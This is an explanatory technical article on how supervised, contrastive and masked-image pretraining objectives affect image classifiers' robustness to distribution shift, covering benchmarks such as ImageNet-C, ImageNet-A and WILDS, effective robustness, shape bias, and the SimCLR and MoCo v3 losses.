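# How the choice of pretraining objective affects robustness to distribution shift: supervised, contrastive and masked image models

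## Pretraining, transfer and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "tumour tissue", to a picture. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and developers rarely train one from scratch. In pretraining, the network adjusts its weights on a large, general image collection to lower a loss, a number that measures its mistakes on a fixed training task. A developer then adapts the pretrained network using labelled images from the task of interest, a step called transfer. The classifier is then often used on pictures unlike any it trained on, such as slides from a hospital that stains its tissue differently, photographs taken in fog, or drawings when the training set held only photographs. A systematic difference of this kind between training and test images is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust to a shift to the extent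 that it remains accurate under it.

The pretraining objective is the loss minimised in the first stage of training. The three main families are supervised models, which predict class labels assigned by people; contrastive models, which match altered views of the same image; and masked image models, which reconstruct hidden patches. Isolating the objective's effect on robustness requires comparing networks that have the same design and see the same images but minimise different losses. This is difficult because published models hardly ever differ in the loss alone, and common measures of robustness can rank the same models in different orders.

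### The network, the transfer step and ImageNet

Most recent comparisons use a vision transformer (ViT), which Google researchers published in 2020. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. One extra learned vector, the class token, joins the sequence. In each layer, every vector is updated with a weighted average of information from the others, a process called attention. The classifier usually uses the final state of the class token as a summary of the whole image. The standard sizes are Base (B), Large (L) and Huge (H), which have 12, 24 and 32 layers and roughly 86, 300 and 630 million weights. "ViT-B/16" is the Base size with 16-pixel patches. The older reference point is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network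 that slides small learned filters across the image.

The backbone is the pretrained network without its classifier, and there are two common ways to adapt it. Fine-tuning trains all its weights on the new task. A linear probe freezes those weights and trains only a linear classifier on the backbone's outputs. The same backbones can rank differently under the two methods, because a probe can use only the information that a linear classifier can extract from the frozen outputs.

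The pretraining images usually come from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, or ImageNet-21k, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*). ImageNet-1k is often also the task on which the networks are tested. A network pretrained on its labels can then be tested directly, because it has already learned the task, while a network pretrained on the same images without labels first needs fine-tuning or a probe.

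### Test sets built around ImageNet

The ImageNet variants below keep the class names but use altered or newly collected images. "In-distribution accuracy" means accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, and "shifted accuracy" means accuracy on a variant.

ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), changes only the pixels of the ImageNet validation photographs. It applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. The protocol discourages training on the test corruptions but allows other distortions, such as uniform noise. A training recipe with heavy augmentation (random alteration of the training images) may therefore come close to the test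 corruptions without formally breaking the protocol.

Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error divides the model's total error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, in per cent, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others; fog, for example, hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 on brightness to 89 on glass blur. SqueezeNet, a compact network, makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but has a higher mCE of 104.4, with a score of 134 on JPEG compression.

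A low mCE may just reflect a low error on clean images. The relative corruption error removes that part by subtracting the clean error before dividing:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on this measure between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption reduced their accuracy by about as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

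ImageNet-R tests recognition of objects in media other than photographs. The original ImageNet annotators were told to collect only photographs, so for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the kinds of image this had excluded, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and sculpture. They searched mainly on Flickr, then had crowd workers pick out the true matches and graduate students check the result. The set holds 30,000 renditions of 200 classes. A ResNet-50 has an error rate of 63.9% on the renditions, against 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. The 7.9% figure is the right clean baseline for ImageNet-R, because the 23.9% error rate in the ImageNet-C study covers all 1,000 classes.

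ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes with 50 black-and-white images each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected the images through Google Image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name, removed irrelevant results by hand, and added flipped and rotated copies to classes with too few images. The images have no colour and little texture, so the network has to rely on outline and layout. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from this set, with the mirrored duplicates removed, so good scores on both are not fully independent evidence.

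In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a test set of 10,000 new images meant to match the original. They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo site, a similar upload period and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, because keeping only the easiest candidates restored the old accuracies almost exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later reanalysis in which correcting for bias in the selection of images reduces the drop to 3.6 points. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all models are tested on the same images, though with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval on a single accuracy can reach about one percentage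 point either way.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed ObjectNet to avoid the regularities of internet photos, in which chairs, for example, stand upright in rooms and face the camera. Crowd workers used a mobile app to photograph household objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. *ObjectNet* reported performance drops of 40–45%. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), questioned the size of the drop because the scenes often contain several objects and the classifiers had to label the whole scene. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), cutting out the target object first improves performance by 20–30%. Clutter therefore explains part of the drop, but a substantial drop remains after cropping.

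ImageNet-A needs more care than the other datasets because its images were chosen to be ones that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs for 200 classes and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded any photograph that either network classified correctly on any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. A second filter limited how often any one misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and people picked 80 of those by hand. Graduate students label about 90% of the final 7,500 images correctly, while DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, labels about 2% correctly.

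A ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A by construction, so it is useless as a baseline there. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary ImageNet accuracy and found that the trend bends sharply at exactly the ResNet-50 level. Models below that level are near chance, while each extra point on ImageNet above it brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Two backbones a point apart on clean images can therefore differ greatly on ImageNet-A, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, leave the set out of some of their plots for this reason. The filter also selected the mistakes of convolutional networks trained on labels, so in a comparison of pretraining objectives, a backbone with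 another design or loss may gain simply by making different mistakes. It is hard to say how much of any given lead comes from this.

### Hospitals, cameras, satellites and drawing styles

The ImageNet variants test a general-purpose classifier on unusual images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests models on shifts that people encounter in practice. It has ten datasets, some of which contain online comments, computer code or molecules instead of images. Each data point belongs to a domain, such as a hospital or a camera. In some datasets, the test domains never appear in training, a setting known as domain generalization. In others, which test subpopulation shift, the same domains appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and the score depends on the domain where the model performs worst.

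Three of the datasets matter most for comparing image backbones:

- iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, with 182 animal species to tell apart. Training and test cameras are disjoint, and they differ in angle, lighting, vegetation and the mix of animals. The score is macro F1, which averages a per-species score so that rare animals count as much as common ones.
- Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The classifier must say whether a patch contains tumour, in slides from a hospital absent from the training set. Differences in staining are probably the main source of variation.
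- FMoW has 523,846 satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

How robust a model appears depends a good deal on the choice of score. In an FMoW example from Koh and colleagues, a model reaches 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and the benchmark records the lower figure.

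Liu and colleagues use these three along with Waterbirds, which they label a WILDS dataset although it is not one of the ten. Its images are birds cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. A network can therefore score well on average by relying on the background, but its worst-group accuracy will be low.

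The fifth dataset, DomainNet, contains images of the same categories in six styles, including paintings, clipart and real photographs. Researchers usually train a model on five styles and test it on the sixth, then repeat this for each style and average the results. DomainNet resembles ImageNet-R but is an easier test, because the model is already trained on several styles during transfer.

### Accuracy on the line

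With so many test sets one might expect a tangle of results, with some models good on clean images and others good under shift. For the most part the opposite happens. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among the 78 that had trained on ImageNet in the standard way, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² of 1.00 and 0.95). Recht and colleagues had already written down such a line for ImageNet-V2, in percentage points:

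new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They rescaled both axes with the probit function (the inverse of the cumulative normal curve) to spread out accuracies near 100% and make the trends straighter. The fit for FMoW has an R² of 0.984. Changing the model size or regularisation, stopping training early, or training on a fraction of the data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

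A natural null hypothesis, then, is that the choice of pretraining objective only moves a model along the line. If so, the objective affects robustness only by changing ordinary accuracy, and a developer could choose between objectives by comparing clean test scores alone.

The linear relationship fails on some datasets, including some of the test sets above. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% in-distribution accuracy whose accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the scatter. The linear fit was also poor on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, when the shift was Gaussian noise (R² of 0.44). On both FMoW and iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line on FMoW and formed a different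 one on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet makes networks somewhat less sensitive to camera angle, which would help with a new camera trap but not with satellite pictures that all look straight down.

They also offer a small theory. Take two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. Let the shift multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and push the centres in a random direction as well. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with Φ⁻¹ for the probit function,

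Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

with high probability, and with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. In high dimensions a random push is nearly perpendicular to everything the classifier uses, so it does almost no harm and all classifiers lose by the same rule. The condition about the direction is the interesting part. Pretraining data can contain information about the coming shift, and then a model may rise above the line. This points towards the images as the thing to watch, though a theorem about linear classifiers on Gaussian clouds cannot settle whether two losses extract the same information from the same images.

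### Effective robustness

Since clean accuracy explains so much, Taori and colleagues proposed to measure what is left over. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where acc_ID is in-distribution accuracy, acc_shift is shifted accuracy, and β is the line fitted on baseline models, in their case the standard ImageNet ones. A model on the line has ρ = 0. The function β belongs to one test set and one group of baselines, so values of ρ from papers with different baselines do not compare directly.

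An invented example shows how the measures part ways. It borrows the ImageNet-V2 line above as β. All figures are percentages except the ratio.

| Invented model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline β | ρ | Ratio of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 57.5 | +2.5 | 0.857 |
| B | 80 | 67 | 68.6 | −1.6 | 0.838 |
| C | 90 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 0 | 0.886 |

Model B's accuracy under shift is seven percentage points higher than model A's, but its effective robustness is lower. B falls short of the 68.6% expected under shift from an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy, while A does better than its clean accuracy predicts. B is therefore the better choice for deployment, but A is more useful for studying whether a training method itself adds robustness.

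The last column gives the ratio of shifted to in-distribution accuracy because some papers call this ratio "effective robustness". Ponnock (2026) does so in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* and notes the conflict with the residual definition, ρ. Both definitions rank models the same way when their clean accuracy is equal, but can disagree otherwise. Along the ImageNet-V2 line, the ratio rises with accuracy, so model C, an ordinary model, ranks first on the ratio but second on ρ. The definitions also disagree outside these invented examples. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rises with longer training while ρ falls.

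A model can also have a high ρ and still be less accurate under shift. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, gave an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 models trained this way had a worst-case accuracy on these frames 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version, because their accuracy had dropped overall. Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, which is the accuracy under shift of a model with the intervention minus that of the same model without it, and ask for both to be positive.

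Robustness to one shift does not guarantee robustness to another. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24), and concluded that synthetic tests are poor substitutes for natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that augmentation designed with corruptions in mind does help on ImageNet-R and on real blurry photographs. But the two groups' findings overlap. Taori's group also measured a large gain on ImageNet-R for the strongest of those augmentations (effective robustness of 11.2 points), and Hendrycks's group found that none of its augmentations helped much when shopfronts came from France instead of North America. Gains on shifts in texture and surface detail seem to carry over to other shifts of the same kind, a pattern that an average over all the test sets would hide.

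### What has to be equal

A difference in robustness can be attributed to the pretraining loss only if the models being compared share the same pretraining images, backbone, training length, training recipe and transfer protocol.

Differences in pretraining images are the first thing to control for, because they can easily be mistaken for an effect of the loss. A network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures does better on ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains many drawings, which ImageNet excludes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times the labelled data of ImageNet-1k, barely reduced the error (from 63.9% to 62.8%). Fang and colleagues controlled for the images properly by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, so that they could train on the same pictures once with class labels and once with captions.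 Even then the information is not equal, since labels provide information that the pixels do not. No control can remove this difference, because it is part of what "supervised" means.

Changing only the backbone or the training recipe can produce robustness gaps as large as those reported between pretraining objectives. With the loss and the training images fixed, Hendrycks and colleagues found that replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152 cut the ImageNet-R error from 63.9% to 58.7%. Keeping ResNet-50 and adding two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut it from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on clean photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% to 8.0%). So when a masked image model with a modern recipe beats a supervised model with an old one on ImageNet-R, the reasons may have nothing to do with masking.

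Differences in training length are easier to overlook. Ponnock compared small vision transformers fine-tuned from a masked-image teacher with others that learned only to copy the teacher's attention patterns. The attention-copying models looked less robust, but some had stopped training early under a rule that halted runs once validation accuracy levelled off. One stopped 145 epochs (passes through the data) before another run that differed only in its random seed. When these models completed their training schedules, the robustness gap fell below the preset threshold for two of three seeds. Accuracy had levelled off before robustness did, at least by the ratio measure. Training for the same number of epochs also does not ensure equal computation, because a contrastive method processes at least two views of each image per pass, while a masked-image encoder may process only the visible patches.

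Details of the transfer protocol other than the choice between fine-tuning and a probe can also affect measured robustness. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that the weight decay used in fine-tuning, a setting that keeps weights small, seemed to change the relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet networks tested without any CIFAR-10 training followed a different linear trend from fine-tuned ones, with accuracy on the original test set and its reproduction closer to equal. After fine-tuning, they followed the usual trend.

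## Supervised pretraining: learning from class labels

Supervised pretraining is the usual baseline for the other two families. Its loss is almost always cross-entropy.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of labelled images, often 256. The program cuts a random rectangle out of each image, sometimes flips it left to right, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In the standard ImageNet setup, the rectangle can cover from 8% to 100% of the image (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

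The backbone turns the crop into a feature vector h. A linear classifier then computes a score for each class k, zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where the weights wₖ and the offset bₖ are learned. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss for the image is

L = −log p_y

The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.91.

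The derivative of L with respect to a score is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for every other class. Suppose the model assigns a photograph of a tabby a probability of 0.6 for "tabby" and 0.3 for "tiger cat". The derivatives are then −0.4 for the tabby score and 0.3 for the tiger cat score, so the update pushes the first up and the second down. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the layers, and the optimiser moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With batches of 256, one pass through ImageNet-1k takes about 5,000 steps.

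### What the loss keeps and what it can discard

Under this formula, any pattern that raises p_y lowers the loss, whether it is the outline of a boat, the grain of its wood or the water around it. A network can classify many images using small local patterns alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that see an image only through small windows. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, the top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

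The loss also does not reward the network for keeping differences within a class. Two airliners with different engine layouts both get a low loss if their feature vectors point the same way. As a result, the features lose information that the training labels did not require, even if a later task needs it. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) call this supervision collapse in *CrossTransformers*.

Researchers trained a network on 712 ImageNet classes and looked up the nearest neighbours of images from classes it had never seen. Only 5% of the neighbours came from the same class as the query, though some mismatches were inevitable because the search included the training classes. Many queries had several neighbours from a single wrong training class. For example, a picture of a knot was matched with several pictures of gila monsters. On another group of unseen classes, this kind of network reached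 about 50% accuracy, against 84% for an equivalent classifier trained on those classes.

Doersch and colleagues then changed half of the training tasks so that each image counted as its own class and the network had to match altered copies of it. In one configuration, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 68.5% on handwritten characters and from 54.4% to 58.1% on traffic signs. Altering the images without the matching task gave accuracies of 51.8% and 48.4%, respectively, so the change of objective seems to have mattered. Under a different normalisation setting, however, the new objective lowered accuracy on bird species from 71.7% to 60.9%.

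It is less clear that collapse hurts robustness. These experiments tested new classes with few labelled examples, whereas ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch keep the old classes and change the style. Fine-tuning may also restore some of what was lost. El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to recognise species in iNaturalist-2019 (*Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*). Accuracy was 75.8% with supervised pretraining, 75.2% with BEiT (a masked image model) and 78.4% with DINO (a self-distillation method).

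Discarding information may also help a network cope with distribution shift, but labels only teach it to ignore variation that occurs in the training images. To get a low loss on "bassoon", a network must give the same answer for a bassoon on stage, in its case and in close-up. If it learned to ignore style in the same way, a change of style could not hurt it, but ImageNet's collectors left out drawings, so its labels don't teach a network to treat drawings and photographs alike. In photographs, a cat's outline and its fur both predict "cat". A line drawing keeps only the outline, so a network that relies on outlines should recognise the cat more reliably than one that relies on fur.

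### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this with images whose shape and texture suggest different categories. They used only pictures that four standard networks classified correctly: 160 of objects on white backgrounds and 48 of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and the four networks each chose one of the 16 categories for every image. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

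| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The same team then replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The model's shape bias was 81%. The architecture, labels and loss were unchanged, so the preference for texture depends on which cues predict the label in the training images, not on cross-entropy alone.

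Hermann and colleagues found that ordinary augmentation can also increase a network's shape bias. Random crops often cut off an object's outline, and replacing them with centre crops raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Keeping the random crops but adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised it to 36.1%. With larger crops, stronger augmentation and longer training as well, it reached 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the training objective had a much smaller effect on shape bias than changing the augmentation.

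Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found similar evidence in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), which directly compared eight contrastive networks, all built on ResNet-50, with 24 supervised convolutional networks. Most of the contrastive networks also had a strong texture bias. The exception was SimCLR, which chose texture in 58–61% of its decisions, about as often as the supervised Inception-V3 (60.7%).

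The team also checked whether the networks failed on the same images. Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Supervised networks agreed with contrastive networks as much as networks of the same type agreed with each other, and much more than either type agreed with humans.

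SimCLR also did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that it had no such advantage over supervised networks trained with the same augmentation. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of the contrastive loss on robustness to these distortions, but the study tested only early contrastive methods and no masked image models.

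### What the cue-conflict test measures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, and often carries colour and pieces of outline with it. They instead removed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces while preserving the edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

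| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 |

The basic ResNet-50 performs fairly well without texture but badly when the parts of the object are broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They also warn that shuffled images resemble the output of some modern augmentations, so the results may make networks trained with those augmentations look better than they are.

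Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They built a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images and ranks the correct answer among all the classes. On this test, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The exact balance may partly depend on their choice of classes, since they picked the texture classes, such as strawberry and brain coral, for being easy to recognise by texture.

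They also found that three contrastive or self-distillation models preferred shape significantly more than a supervised baseline did, a difference that did not appear with the older images. But the baseline had trained with random crops only, so the difference in augmentation could explain the result just as well as the difference in loss.

Shape bias might be a poor guide to robustness even if it could be measured perfectly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways and found that shape bias and similar measures were not enough to predict how well a model generalises.

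### Vision transformers

Most of the early evidence came from convolutional networks, but recent comparisons of pretraining objectives mostly use vision transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that supervised transformers had a stronger shape bias than convolutional networks of similar size. When they blacked out half of the patches in each image, DeiT-S, a small transformer trained on ImageNet, still had 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%.

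Attention may explain part of this gap, but the test favors transformers. The blacked-out squares match the transformer's patch grid, so it receives the remaining patches intact, while a convolutional network's filters run across the black edges. Transformers also usually train with heavy augmentation. In Burgert and colleagues' 6×6 shuffle test, a modern training recipe brought ResNet-50 to 62%, close to the ViT's 64%, although the ViT has more than three times as many weights.

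*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) and *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) both report that transformers with 32-pixel patches rely more on shape than those with 16-pixel patches, even though the smaller patches give better accuracy on clean images. Any comparison of pretraining objectives therefore has to hold patch size fixed.

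The largest gap between supervised and other transformers appears in a test of whole-object shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both. A supervised ViT-B/16 succeeded on 23.6% of pairs and a ResNet-50 on 16.7%. DINOv2-B/14, a self-supervised transformer, reached 61.1%.

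This could mean that training on class labels doesn't teach models how the parts of an object fit together. But DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. The test does seem to measure something that shape bias doesn't. Across the 86 models, test scores correlated more strongly with robustness to noise than shape bias did (r = 0.81 against 0.62), and training on stylised images raised shape bias but barely changed the test scores.

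### The number and fineness of the labels

The information a supervised network can discard depends on how people drew the class boundaries. ImageNet-1k puts all commercial airliners in one class, so telling them apart does not reduce the loss. But it divides dogs into many breeds, so a network has to detect small differences between animals with similar shapes. Hermann and colleagues suggested that this might make networks rely on texture, since fur separates many breeds better than outline does. If so, label-free objectives should reduce texture bias, but in their experiments some reduced it and others increased it.

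Each label can also carry more information when there are more classes. It conveys at most about 10 bits with 1,000 classes and about 14 bits with the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21k. Training on finer labels should therefore preserve more of the variation within broad categories, which could help if the new task depends on that variation. It could also make a network more sensitive to details that a change of style removes. Results from ImageNet-21k alone cannot show whether finer labels improve robustness, because the dataset adds images along with classes.

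At the extreme, every image is its own class. The network must then tell each picture from all the others, so it can no longer merge two airliners just because they share a label. Many contrastive methods are based on this idea, as is the extra task that Doersch and colleagues used to counter collapse.

### The modern supervised recipe

A basic recipe uses random crops, flips and about 90 epochs of training. Modern recipes add several components, most of them meant to raise ordinary accuracy. Robustness to the shifts named below is therefore a plausible side benefit, inferred from what each component does.

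- RandAugment applies a few random operations from a fixed list, such as rotation, shearing and changes to colour, contrast or brightness. It could help with new lighting, cameras or tissue stains, and a little with new viewpoints. Its colour changes might also help with artistic renditions. Brightness and contrast are themselves two of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, so some of any gain there may come from training on something close to the test.
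- Mixup blends two images, x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and weights the losses for their two labels by λ and 1 − λ. Each object looks faint and has unrelated detail laid over it, so the likeliest benefits are with fog, low contrast and noise.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. The network has to recognise objects from whatever parts remain visible, which could help with occlusion and with cluttered scenes like those in ObjectNet. It leaves texture and colour alone, so there is little reason to expect better results on sketches.
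- Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. It does not alter the images and has no obvious link to a particular shift. If it helps, it probably does so by raising in-distribution accuracy.
- Long schedules, often of 300 epochs or more, give the network time to learn from images that augmentation has made harder. They should mainly strengthen the effects of the other components. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, going from 90 to 270 epochs raised shape bias from 55.2% to 62.2% but left accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch almost unchanged.

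Some evidence suggests that the mixing methods change what a network learns. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 models and found that augmentations which mix images or mask regions made networks better at using both shape and texture. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the modern recipe changed augmentation, regularisation and training length together, so its large gain on shuffled images cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

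## Contrastive learning and self-distillation

Contrastive learning and self-distillation train without labels, so they use augmentation to determine which images should get similar features. Both make two randomly altered copies of an image, called views, and train the network to give them the same output. The network could do this by giving every image the same output, a failure known as collapse, and the two approaches differ mainly in how they prevent it. Contrastive learning pushes the outputs for different images apart. Self-distillation relies on differences between two copies of the network and never directly compares different images.

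### SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method with few parts. A training step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each, using random crops, flips, colour distortion and blur. A batch of 4,096 images gives 8,192 views.
2. The backbone, usually a ResNet-50, turns each view into a feature vector h.
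3. A projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, turns h into a shorter vector z of 128 numbers.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of views, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which ranges from −1 to 1.
5. The loss compares each view's similarity to its partner with its similarity to all the other views.

If i and j are the two views of one image, the loss for i is

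ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum covers every view in the batch except i itself. View j is the positive, and the other 2(N − 1) views are negatives. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This type of loss, called InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy loss of supervised training with views in place of classes, so the network is trained to pick out view j from the other views in the batch.

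Suppose a view has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 to two negatives, and τ is 0.5. Dividing by τ gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. The partner's share of the total is 4.95/7.67, or 0.646, so the loss is −log 0.646 ≈ 0.44. Equal similarities would give a loss of 1.10.

The derivatives of the loss are −0.71 for the similarity to the partner and 0.39 and 0.32 for the similarities to the two negatives, so training pushes the closer negative away harder. A lower temperature strengthens this effect. At τ = 0.1, the closer negative receives 73% of the total push on the negatives, up from 55%.

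After pretraining, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the backbone. Because the loss acts on the head's output z, the backbone's output h can retain information that the head removes. The features used for transfer may therefore be less invariant than z.

### MoCo v3

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) adapted this approach to transformers in MoCo v3, which keeps the InfoNCE loss but uses two encoders. The first has a backbone, a projection head and a prediction head, and learns by gradient descent. The second lacks the prediction head, and its weights are a moving average of the first encoder's. Each view passes through both encoders, and the loss matches the first encoder's output for one view with the second's output for the other. Earlier versions of MoCo kept a queue of old outputs as negatives. MoCo v3 instead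 takes its negatives from a large batch, typically of 4,096 images.

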